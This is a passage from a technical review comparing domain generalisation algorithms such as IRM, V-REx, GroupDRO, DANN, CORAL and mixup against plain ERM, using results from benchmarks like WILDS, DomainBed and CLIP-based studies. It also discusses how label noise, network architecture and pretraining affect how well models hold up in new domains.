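Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, created the shifts themselves, so that they could vary one condition at a time. Each of their six image datasets has a label and one other attribute that should not matter. In dSprites, a collection of simple coloured shapes, the label is the shape and the other attribute is the colour. They constructed three kinds of training set:

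- **Spurious correlation:** certain colours usually go with certain shapes.
- **Low-data drift:** some colours are rare.
- **Unseen data:** some colours are missing.

At test time, all colours and all shapes are equally common, and colour is unrelated to shape. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, including IRM, CORAL, DANN and mixup between domains, but not GroupDRO or V-REx. Their baseline was a ResNet trained with rare combinations sampled more often, so it already had the benefit of balanced data.

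CycleGAN, a network that learns to change an attribute of an image, gave the most consistent gains under spurious correlation because it can generate the missing combinations. Most of the domain generalisation algorithms helped somewhat under low-data drift. DANN performed well fairly consistently on unseen data, and was among the best methods on Camelyon17. But the domain generalisation algorithms were rarely much better than ordinary data augmentation, such as random crops and flips.

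OoD-Bench only weakly supports the result for DANN. In its experiments, DANN beat ERM by 0.2 points on Camelyon17 but lost to it on the other three datasets with diversity shift.

The kind of shift alone did not predict the result. When Wiles and colleagues swapped the roles of shape and colour in dSprites, making colour the label and leaving some shapes out of training, every method generalised perfectly. The effect of augmentation also depended on the dataset. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but lowered accuracy on the tissue scans of Camelyon17.

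### Noisy labels

Wiles and colleagues also added errors to the training labels, and the methods' ranking stayed fairly stable. In theory, though, label noise could give some of the six algorithms an advantage. Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that the noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features.

Their argument compares two ways in which a large model can fit all its training data. It can use the stable feature and memorise the mislabelled examples, or use the spurious feature and memorise every example that this feature gets wrong. Suppose the spurious feature matches the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and noise flips a share $\eta$ of the labels. The stable solution has to memorise $n\eta$ examples. The spurious solution has to memorise

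$$n\,[\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)] \;=\; n\eta + n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples, $\gamma$ = 90% and no noise, a classifier using only the stable feature misclassifies 0 examples, and one using only the spurious feature misclassifies 100. With 25% noise, they misclassify 250 and 300. The noise halves the stable feature's advantage, from 100 examples to 50.

This matters because gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. Memorising an example requires larger weights, but so may the stable feature itself, if it is harder to learn than the spurious one. For linear classifiers with many more inputs than examples, Qiao and Low prove that the spurious solution is likely to have the smaller weights if

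$$\lVert w_{\text{stable}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{spurious}}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side is the extra cost of using the stable feature, and $C$ is the average cost of memorising one example. More data raises the right side, while more noise or a stronger spurious link lowers it, which favours the wrong solution.

IRM makes memorising harder. For a single example, the gradient of IRMv1 is ERM's gradient multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the network's confidence. With $\lambda = 100$, the formula gives a negative coefficient while the network assigns the example's label a probability between about 50% and 78%. In that range, training pushes the probability back down, so the network has to get past this barrier before it can memorise the example. V-REx has a similar property. GroupDRO has no such barrier but slows memorisation early in training.

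Qiao and Low tested the algorithms on a version of Coloured MNIST with controlled label noise. With hardly any noise, ERM was competitive. As they added noise, IRM and V-REx did much better than ERM and mixup, and GroupDRO did slightly worse than IRM and V-REx. When they trained four times as long with 25% noise, GroupDRO memorised the wrong labels much as ERM and mixup did, while IRM and V-REx largely did not.

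The advantage mostly disappeared on photographs. The table shows worst-group accuracy without added noise and with 10% of the labels changed. In the "plus" versions of the datasets, the algorithms had two training domains with different shares of rare examples, while in the ordinary versions each group was its own domain.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
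| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 → 64.6 | 78.5 → 63.3 | 78.3 → 66.6 | 82.6 → 65.6 | 79.8 → 61.8 |
| Waterbirds | 86.7 → 61.4 | 87.0 → 58.8 | 87.4 → 59.2 | 84.9 → 61.9 | 88.0 → 56.9 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 → 65.4 | 75.4 → 62.4 | 73.9 → 69.9 | 71.9 → 61.7 | 71.1 → 64.6 |
| CelebA | 88.1 → 63.1 | 88.0 → 59.3 | 89.3 → 60.2 | 87.6 → 63.0 | 86.9 → 61.7 |

With noisy labels, IRM is behind ERM on all four datasets. V-REx leads on the two "plus" datasets by more than the two methods' combined errors, but trails on the other two. One likely reason is that the training domains were too similar. The strength of the spurious link differed between domains by less than 2 percentage points in the "plus" datasets, compared with 10 in Coloured MNIST. The networks were also pretrained, so they needed fewer training steps and had less time to memorise anything.

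Mixup did better when the shift was a new style or place and the labels were noisy. Qiao and Low found it consistently ahead on four DomainBed datasets, with ERM close behind. On Office-Home with 10% noise, mixup scored 63.9% and ERM 62.2% (both ±0.1), while IRM and V-REx scored about 61%. Mixup has no protection against noise under their theory, but the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that blending examples makes random labels harder to memorise.

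### Stronger shifts and more training domains

A benchmark with one test domain measures an algorithm at only one strength of shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) varied the strength by adding random noise to MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. They trained on clean images and images with a noise level of 0.08, then tested at levels up to 0.8.

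The table shows accuracy at two noise levels for a small convolutional network and ResNet-50. Each figure is the average of the three best of 20 models, which Li and colleagues chose by accuracy at noise level 0.32.

| Algorithm | Small network, 0.32 | Small network, 0.48 | ResNet-50, 0.32 | ResNet-50, 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 54.8% |
| IRM | 78.7% | 38.0% | 95.7% | 56.6% |
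| V-REx | 90.1% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| GroupDRO | 74.0% | 29.9% | 82.4% | 30.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 26.6% |

In the small network, mixup's lead over ERM grows from 15 points to 43 as the noise increases, and V-REx's grows from 12 to 27. These gains are far larger than the variation between models. GroupDRO moves from slightly behind ERM to slightly ahead, a change within that variation. With ResNet-50, V-REx and mixup fall well behind ERM at the lower noise level, and V-REx stays clearly behind at the higher one. So a ranking of the algorithms at one noise level or with one network may not hold for another.

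Adding noisier domains to the training data reduced the problem but was far from solving it. In theory, more domains should help IRM in particular, since each can expose another unstable feature. Qiao and Low suggest that extra domains could also help ERM, because a network would have to learn a different shortcut for each one, which might be harder than learning the stable feature.

Adding training domains can also reduce accuracy. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) added domains while keeping the training budget fixed, and accuracy in the unseen domain rose at first and then fell. They attribute the fall to the growing number of constraints, since each added domain creates more pairs of domains whose features have to match within each class. They prove that, under exact matching, adding domains can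 never increase the information that the best features carry about the label.

Suppose a marker of disease is reliable in scans from hospitals A and B but looks different at hospital C. Matching features across all three hospitals would discard the marker, although it might have worked at a fourth hospital similar to A. However, losing information is not always harmful. The background in a picture of a cow also helps predict the label, but a model that relies on it can fail when the background changes. The fixed budget may also have contributed to the fall by leaving less training for each domain. Nguyen and colleagues use the result to motivate their method, which matches features only within subsets of the domains.

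### Ten datasets from real applications

Many of the shifts so far are artificial, such as the shift from cartoons to photographs, which few applications involve. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications, and compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO. They chose hyperparameters on validation domains separate from the training and test domains. The table gives results for seven of the datasets, with the standard deviation between runs. The measure is accuracy, except for the camera traps, where it is an F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases.

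| Test data | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera traps | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 32.8 ± 0.1 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |
| Cell images from new laboratory batches | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.1 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 28.4 ± 0.3 |
| Later satellite images, worst region | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 31.7 ± 1.2 |
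| Online comments, worst group (CivilComments) | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 65.6 ± 1.3 |
| Reviews by new customers, 10th percentile | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 52.9 ± 0.8 |
| Code from new software projects | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 64.3 ± 0.2 | 65.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 |

The only large gains are on CivilComments, where the test groups also occur in training and some are rare. GroupDRO beats ERM there by 14 points, about four times ERM's standard deviation. CORAL and IRM also improve on ERM, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which sampled the rare groups more often. Idrissi and colleagues later found that simple balancing does at least as well as GroupDRO on this dataset.

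CORAL's 1.8-point lead over ERM on the camera traps is the only gain in the tests on new domains, and it barely exceeds ERM's standard deviation. In OoD-Bench, however, CORAL scored 4.3 points below ERM on Terra Incognita, another camera-trap dataset. The difference may be partly because Terra Incognita has four cameras, while the first dataset has 323.

Some of the losses to ERM are much clearer. IRM's accuracy on cell images is less than a third of ERM's. In code completion, the three algorithms trail ERM by only 2 to 4 points, but the runs vary so little that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. None of the algorithms beat ERM on the other three datasets either: wheat photographs, satellite images for estimating wealth, and molecular graphs.

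On Camelyon17, results vary too much between runs to rank the algorithms. ERM's score of 70.3% is 24 points below its score in OoD-Bench, which used a different network and training setup. That difference is larger than any between algorithms in either benchmark.

Koh and colleagues also found that validating on separate domains gave test results as good as or better than validating on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite in DomainBed. The difference may arise because many WILDS datasets have dozens or hundreds of domains, so setting a few aside does little harm to training and the remaining domains still resemble the test data.

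### Tables of numbers and tissue slides

Nearly all the tasks in *WILDS* are classification. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) tested regression on tabular data, using a plain multilayer network and DomainBed's search procedure. Two datasets, one simulated and one real, cover the power consumption of cargo ships, with test data from later dates and different wind speeds. The third covers temperature forecasting, with test data from later dates and different climates. *Wild-Tab* compared ten methods, including ERM and all six algorithms in this report except mixup. The table gives the mean absolute error in the new conditions, so lower is better.

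| Algorithm | Simulated ships (kW) | Real ships (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 ± 16 | 1,576 ± 133 | 1.741 ± 0.008 |
| IRM | 934 ± 20 | 1,782 ± 168 | 1.737 ± 0.016 |
| V-REx | 1,094 ± 99 | 1,628 ± 49 | 1.739 ± 0.003 |
| GroupDRO | 934 ± 15 | 1,784 ± 63 | 1.734 ± 0.016 |
| DANN | 1,029 ± 63 | 1,714 ± 78 | 1.770 ± 0.014 |
| CORAL | 916 ± 8 | 1,679 ± 184 | 1.741 ± 0.005 |

ERM left plenty of room for improvement on the real ships, where its error was 58% higher in new conditions than in familiar ones, but none of the five algorithms reduced that error. On the simulated ships, CORAL's gain was less than 2%, about the same as the variation in ERM's own results. On temperature, the algorithms beat ERM by less than a hundredth of a degree.

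Validation error was a poor guide to test error here too. On the real ships, CORAL had a lower error than ERM on the validation data from new conditions (618 kW compared with 628 kW), but a higher error on the test data.

The pattern in pathology is similar. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compares how well 28 training methods distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes. The 20,552 small images come from five domains, covering several kinds of tumour in humans and dogs, and each domain served in turn as the test domain. All the methods used validation data from the training domains, but each was tried with only three random hyperparameter settings, which is few for an algorithm like DANN.

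| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| ERM with stain augmentation | 76.0 ± 0.4 |
| CORAL | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| ERM | 74.7 ± 0.2 |
| Mixup | 74.7 ± 0.3 |
| GroupDRO | 74.5 ± 0.4 |
| V-REx | 74.3 ± 0.2 |
| DANN | 74.2 ± 0.4 |
| IRM | 72.9 ± 0.5 |

CORAL's lead over ERM is within the margin of error, while IRM is clearly worse. The best score came from plain training on images with artificially varied stain colours, which imitate a real difference between domains because laboratories stain tissue differently. Random colour changes need not resemble this variation, which helps to explain why they did harm when Wiles and colleagues tried them on tissue scans.

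### Several kinds of input

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight methods for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, tried the default settings and ten random alternatives for each method, and selected models by validation on the training domains. The eight methods include none of this report's six algorithms by name, but one of them, JAT, uses gradient reversal like DANN, applying it both to each input's features separately and to the combined features.

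The table shows average accuracy in new domains. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target domain itself, which indicates how much room there was to improve.

| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens (video, sound, motion) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoons (same inputs) | 67.9% | 69.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
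| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which understates gains of 8 points on motor faults and 5 on kitchen actions. Their stronger point is that no method is best on every task. MBCD had the best average on kitchen actions from video and sound but came last on motor faults, below ERM.

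JAT beat ERM in average accuracy on all four tasks. On the two action tasks, it also beat ERM with every pair of inputs tested, by up to 4.1 points. This is more consistent than DANN's record on images, and may mean that adversarial matching works better when each input has its own domain classifier. But the spread between runs isn't reported, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller gains are real.

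### Language models

Language models fit the same pattern in *WILDS*, where GroupDRO helped with rare groups in online comments but not with new reviewers or new software projects.

The rare-group setting also suggests using GroupDRO in pretraining to set the mixture of training text. The groups are sources such as web pages, books and code, and the group weights determine how often training draws from each. Raw losses would be a poor guide to these weights, because some text stays hard to predict however long a model trains. Suppose a model's average loss is 3.0 on forum posts and 1.5 on code, while a reference model reaches 2.9 and 1.0. With raw losses, GroupDRO would put more weight on the forum posts, although the model has little left to learn from them. Subtracting the reference losses leaves 0.1 and 0.5, which shifts the weight to code. This remedies the weakness GroupDRO has when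 one group's labels are noisier than the rest.

In preference training, a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If 90% of the choices come from one country, the average loss mostly reflects that country's preferences. With countries as groups, GroupDRO would give more weight to the country whose choices the model predicts worst. A group with inconsistent preferences could again get too much weight. In both uses, GroupDRO's guarantee covers new mixtures of the groups in the training data, but not a country or kind of text missing from that data.

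## Does the network or its pretraining matter more than the algorithm on images?

The network or its pretraining usually matters more. On the standard image benchmarks, a better network or better pretraining has often raised ERM's accuracy in new domains by five points or more, while the best of the six algorithms has usually added one or two. Some newer algorithms add more, often by making better use of what a network learned in pretraining.

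Four names come up repeatedly:

- **ResNet** is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and ResNet-50 has 50.
- **Vision transformer (ViT)** cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them. ViT-S/16 is a small version and ViT-B/16 a larger one, both with patches of 16 × 16 pixels.
- **CLIP** trains an image network and a text network together, typically on at least 400 million captioned images, so that the features of each image match those of its caption.
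- **DINOv2** trains a vision transformer without captions or labels, by making altered versions of the same image produce similar features.

CLIP and DINOv2 are pretraining methods that researchers mostly use with vision transformers. Comparing CLIP with an ordinary ResNet-50 therefore often changes the architecture, the data and the training method at once.

### A larger ResNet

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz changed only the size of the network, training ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with ERM in DomainBed, both from ImageNet weights. The last column of the table shows the gain over ERM on ResNet-50 from CORAL, the best of the six algorithms there.

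| Dataset | ERM, ResNet-18 | ERM, ResNet-50 | Gain from larger network | Gain from CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 75.8 | 77.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| PACS | 79.1 | 85.5 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Office-Home | 60.0 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 40.0 | 46.1 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| DomainNet | 35.3 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **58.0** | **63.3** | **5.3** | **1.3** |

The larger network helped more than CORAL on every dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report a smaller average gain of 3.7 points because they include the two MNIST datasets, where the network stayed the same. Data augmentation added 0.5 points on average, but about 5 on Terra Incognita.

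Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in new domains may depend mainly on ImageNet accuracy. In *Back-to-Bones*, Angarano, Martini and colleagues (2022) found support for this when they compared many backbones, from ResNets to transformers. Accuracy on ordinary large-scale classification correlated linearly with accuracy in new domains. ERM on a strong backbone, with effective data augmentation, also beat recent specialised algorithms. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, point out that most earlier work had used ResNets pretrained on ImageNet and paid little attention to how that choice affected results.

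### From ResNet to vision transformer

A transformer can help even if it is no larger than ResNet-50. In *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) used ERM to train ViT-S/16, which has 21.8 million weights compared with ResNet-50's 25.6 million. They also built a modified transformer, GMoE. In the table, the ResNet-50 scores come from DomainBed, and the second row gives the best score among the six algorithms on each dataset.

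| Training and backbone | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 |
| Best of the six, ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.9 | 41.5 |
| ERM, ViT-S/16 | 86.2 | 79.7 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 |
| ERM, GMoE | 88.1 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 |

With plain training, ViT-S/16 matched or beat the best of the six algorithms on every dataset except the camera-trap dataset Terra Incognita, where it was 5.9 points behind. It also scored two points below ResNet-50 on the tissue scans of Camelyon17. Not all transformers are weak on camera-trap images. *Self-Distilled Vision Transformer for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 48.1% on Terra Incognita for another small transformer, T2T-ViT-14, with plain training. That model averaged 67.1% over the five datasets, while CORAL on ResNet-50 averaged 64.6% in DomainBed.

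Li and colleagues explain the advantage by how well an architecture fits the rule it has to learn. They split the network into $n$ modules and the rule into $n$ steps, and let $M_i$ be the number of examples that module $i$ needs to learn its step. The whole rule then has the cost

$$n \cdot \max_i M_i$$

Li and colleagues multiply the number of modules in a network by the number of examples needed to learn the hardest step of a rule. They prove that ERM generalises if this product is no larger than the number of training examples for the stable rule, and fails if the same is true for the spurious rule. They argue that only one rule can meet this condition when the required precision is high enough. For example, suppose a network has three modules, and the hardest step takes 500 examples to learn for a shape rule and 4,000 for a texture rule. The products are 1,500 and 12,000, so with 5,000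 training images the network can learn the shape rule but not the texture rule.

The proof assumes error-free labels and training data that cover the features seen at test time. For real images, the explanation relies on earlier evidence that attention relies more on shape and convolution more on texture. This fits Office-Home and DomainNet, where a change of style often alters an object's texture but keeps its shape.

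GMoE takes the idea further by replacing one shared block in some layers with several "expert" blocks. A router sends each image patch to the experts that suit it. A line drawing of an elephant lacks the grey colour but keeps the large ears and trunk, and different experts could specialise in such parts. When Li and colleagues tested this on bird pictures, some experts received mostly background patches and another mostly legs, although the router had no labels for these parts.

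Their test with a single training domain isolates the effect of the backbone, because algorithms that compare domains need at least two. After training only on DomainNet's paintings, ViT-S/16 beat ResNet-50 by a relative 10% on new paintings and 39% on the other five domains. Quick drawings inflate the second figure, because a rise from 2.2% to 5.0% counts as a 127% improvement. In percentage points, the transformer gained 6.3 on paintings and 4.4 on average elsewhere. Its advantage in new domains may therefore largely reflect better image recognition in general.

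### Architecture or pretraining?

The advantage of transformers depends on pretraining. *SimpleDG* (2022) compared ResNet-18 with vision transformers on NICO. Without pretraining, ResNet-18 was clearly better in new domains, while the transformers fitted the training data more closely but generalised poorly. With pretrained weights, the transformers did better in new domains.

Pretraining also makes a large difference when the architecture stays the same. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy on Office-Home for ResNet-50 trained with ERM from several sets of pretrained weights. Accuracy was 65.5% after supervised pretraining, which uses ImageNet's labels. After self-supervised pretraining, which uses only the images, it ranged from 34.2% to 57.3%, depending on the method. That range is far wider than any gap between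 the six algorithms and ERM on this dataset. With supervised pretraining, accuracy also varied by architecture, from 58.5% for ResNet-18 to 65.5% for ResNet-50 and 73.5% for ViT-B/16.

### Does the ranking of the algorithms survive?

Yu and colleagues also ran ten algorithms, including ERM and four of the six covered here, from different starting weights. The first three columns below give averages over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO++, which is related to NICO but larger, with 88,866 photographs. The last two columns give results for networks trained from random weights, which they tried only on the two largest datasets.

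| Algorithm | ResNet-50, supervised | ResNet-50, self-supervised | ViT-B/16, self-supervised | ResNet-50, random: DomainNet | ResNet-50, random: NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 | 33.3 | 49.1 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 | 33.3 | 48.7 |
| GroupDRO | 67.6 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 29.3 | 49.9 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| Mixup | 69.6 | 66.3 | 71.9 | 34.5 | 58.8 |

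With pretrained weights, the order of these algorithms is fairly stable. CORAL is first or tied for first, mixup is level with ERM or slightly ahead, and IRM and GroupDRO are behind. The gaps between them vary much more. CORAL leads ERM by 2.1 points on the self-supervised ResNet-50 but by only 0.1 on the transformer, while ERM's own score differs by 6.1 points between those two backbones.

One of the largest gaps in DomainBed also nearly disappears with the self-supervised ResNet-50, where IRM is only 0.2 points behind ERM on DomainNet instead of 7. Yu and colleagues trained on this dataset for 15,000 steps instead of 5,000, because the training loss had not settled after 5,000. DomainBed's shorter training may have hurt IRM more than ERM.

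The ranking does not hold without pretraining. CORAL falls behind ERM on both datasets, while mixup leads by 9.7 points on NICO++ and 1.2 on DomainNet. Mixup makes memorisation harder, which may help most when a network is trained from scratch on relatively few images. This could explain its smaller lead on DomainNet, which has more than six times as many images as NICO++.

Yu and colleagues did not test DANN or V-REx, but the experiment with noisy digits showed that changing the network can reverse V-REx's lead over ERM.

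Other algorithms changed rank more. Representation self-challenging rose from seventh with supervised weights to second on both self-supervised backbones. Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth on one and sixth on the other. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) likewise reports that the ranking of its baseline methods changed significantly between ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, stayed first among the ten on all three pretrained backbones and also beat ERM when the network was not pretrained.

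A stronger backbone can shrink an algorithm's gain over ERM, even when the algorithm keeps its rank. On DomainNet, SWAD gained 5.3 points over ERM with ResNet-50 but only 0.9 with GMoE. Fish, which encourages gradients from different domains to agree, gained 1.5 points with ResNet-50 and 0.1 with GMoE. *Prompt Vision Transformer for Domain Generalization* (2022) reran earlier algorithms on ViT-B/16 and averaged the results over four datasets. Moving from ResNet-50 to this transformer raised ERM's average by 3.8 points. On the transformer, the best earlier algorithm beat ERM by 0.4 points, and the paper's own method beat it by 1.4.

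### Has pretraining already covered the test domain?

A pretrained network may do well on an "unseen" domain because its pretraining data included similar images. For example, a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on photographs, even if its later training data contain only drawings.

Yu and colleagues compared ERM training that updates the whole network with ERM training that updates only the last layer, which relies much more on the pretrained features. On Office-Home, updating only the last layer scored 67.9%, compared with 65.5% for the whole network, although updating everything should work better if the training domains teach the network useful features. The 2.4-point gain is slightly larger than CORAL's lead over ERM on the same dataset in DomainBed.

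The effect of updating only the last layer, rather than the whole network, depends on how closely the test domain resembles ImageNet. On the photographs in PACS, the two approaches scored almost the same (97.7% and 97.4%). On the sketches, updating only the last layer scored 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the whole network. With self-supervised weights, updating the whole network also scored higher on Office-Home, at 57.3% compared with 43.4%.

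Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised pretraining leaks information about the test domains. They recommend starting from self-supervised or random weights when comparing algorithms, but using the strongest available weights in applications. Their evidence for leakage is indirect and may have other explanations. Updating the whole network can damage good pretrained features, and self-supervised features may need more adjustment before a single layer can use them.

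The rankings give the advice some support. Yu and colleagues compared the ranking of algorithms under each type of pretrained weights with the ranking under random weights, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.26 for supervised weights and about 0.6 for both kinds of self-supervised weights. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only ten algorithms.

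They also recommend testing each trained model on several new domains, because hyperparameters that happen to suit one test domain are less likely to suit three. On three domains of NICO++, choosing hyperparameters with test data raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each domain had its own hyperparameters, but by only 0.72 points when all three shared them.

Web-scale pretraining makes it harder to test a model on styles it hasn't seen, because the web contains sketches, paintings and clip art as well as photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on subsets of the web dataset LAION that exclude the styles of particular test sets. They found that seeing the test style in pretraining accounts for a substantial part of CLIP's performance.

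#### Splitting the test images

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked which individual images benefit from pretraining. For each test image $x$, they took the features $f_I(x)$ from a CLIP model that had not yet trained on the benchmark. They compared these with the text features $f_T(t)$ of the correct label, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog":

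$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle f_I(x),\, f_T(t)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(t)\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features, so it is higher when they point in similar directions. Teterwak and colleagues called images above 0.21 well aligned and those below it poorly aligned. They removed images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the label as text.

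Alignment was a much better predictor of accuracy after further training than the image's similarity to its closest match in the pretraining data. Having seen a similar image therefore seems to matter less than having learned to connect the image with the right words.

The table gives average accuracy over five DomainBed datasets. All the models use the same CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16. CORAL is the only one of the six algorithms included, and the other methods in the table are newer. MIRO keeps features close to the pretrained ones, and CLIPood also uses CLIP's text features and averages the new weights with the old.

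| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Trained on the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

CORAL trails ERM on both parts, so its small advantage in DomainBed did not carry over to this backbone. Training CLIP with ERM lowered its overall accuracy by six points. The newer methods avoid this loss by limiting how far training moves the network from its starting point. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended hyperparameters rather than tuning them all the same way, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

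Every method scores at least 24 points lower on the poorly aligned images. Some of that drop comes from the images themselves, which tend to show smaller objects, often in cluttered scenes. Even the model trained on the target domain scores 15 points lower on them. CLIPood trails that model by 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones, and these gaps are a fairer measure of what pretraining leaves unsolved than the full drop.

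In Teterwak and colleagues' results, CLIPood improved on CLIP before further training by 9.0 points for poorly aligned images and only 5.7 for well-aligned ones, so it did learn something useful from the training domains. These gains suggest a milder conclusion than theirs, which is that current methods exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalise. The hardest case was Terra Incognita, where CLIPood reached 19.9% on poorly aligned images, compared with 83.2% for the model trained on the target domain.

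### What strong backbones leave for algorithms to do

PACS has almost no room left for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* used ERM to train only a linear classifier on frozen features, and also tried adding a short description of the image's style, such as "a pencil sketch", as a second input.

| Frozen backbone | ERM | ERM with style description |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.6 | 89.0 |
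| DINOv2, large | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| CLIP, small | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| CLIP, large | 98.6 | 98.6 |

The large CLIP model matches the best published result in that comparison, which came from a specialised method called PromptStyler. An algorithm could improve on the CLIP model's result by at most 1.4 points. The style description helps the small models more than the large ones, and makes no difference to the largest CLIP model. DINOv2 reaches 96.1% despite learning without captions or labels, although its pretraining images may have included drawings.

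Other benchmarks are less saturated. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that a linear classifier on CLIP's ViT-B/16 scores 97.2% on PACS but only 57.3% on Terra Incognita and 58.2% on DomainNet. They compared newer methods with this baseline on several backbones. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
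|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 64.0 | 75.7 |
| MIRO | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| GESTUR | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| RISE | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| VL2V | 68.3 | 77.7 |
| Text-anchored bottleneck | 75.4 | 86.3 |

On ResNet-50, all the methods beat the linear classifier. On CLIP, MIRO, GESTUR and RISE scored below it, and VL2V's lead shrank from 4.3 points to 2.0. Methods designed for CLIP did better, with CLIPood reaching 78.6%. The ResNet-50 baseline may be too high, since it scored 86.2% on PACS, while Yu and colleagues got 67.3% by training the last layer of a similar network. If so, the methods gained more on ResNet-50 than the table suggests, and the difference from CLIP is even larger.

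Lyou and colleagues' own method, in the last row, is strong evidence that algorithms can still matter. It beats the linear classifier by more than ten points on both backbones, and on ResNet-50 it gains nearly as much as the linear classifier does from switching to CLIP. The method gives each class a fixed anchor, the CLIP text features of "a photo of a [class]". Training pulls each image's features towards its class's anchor and packs each class's features closely together.

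The packing term rewards features for pointing in similar directions, which makes their average longer. Every feature has length 1, so the average of two features has length 1 if they point the same way and 0.71 if they are at right angles. With ResNet-50 on DomainNet, accuracy was 35.5% when training only matched images to the right anchors, and 57.6% when it also included the packing term.

Some of this success still comes from pretraining, because a pretrained text network supplies the anchors. Replacing them with random anchors lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.0% to 76.6% on Office-Home, but from 58.3% to 36.4% on DomainNet, which has 345 classes.

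## What happens when all six run on three graph architectures?

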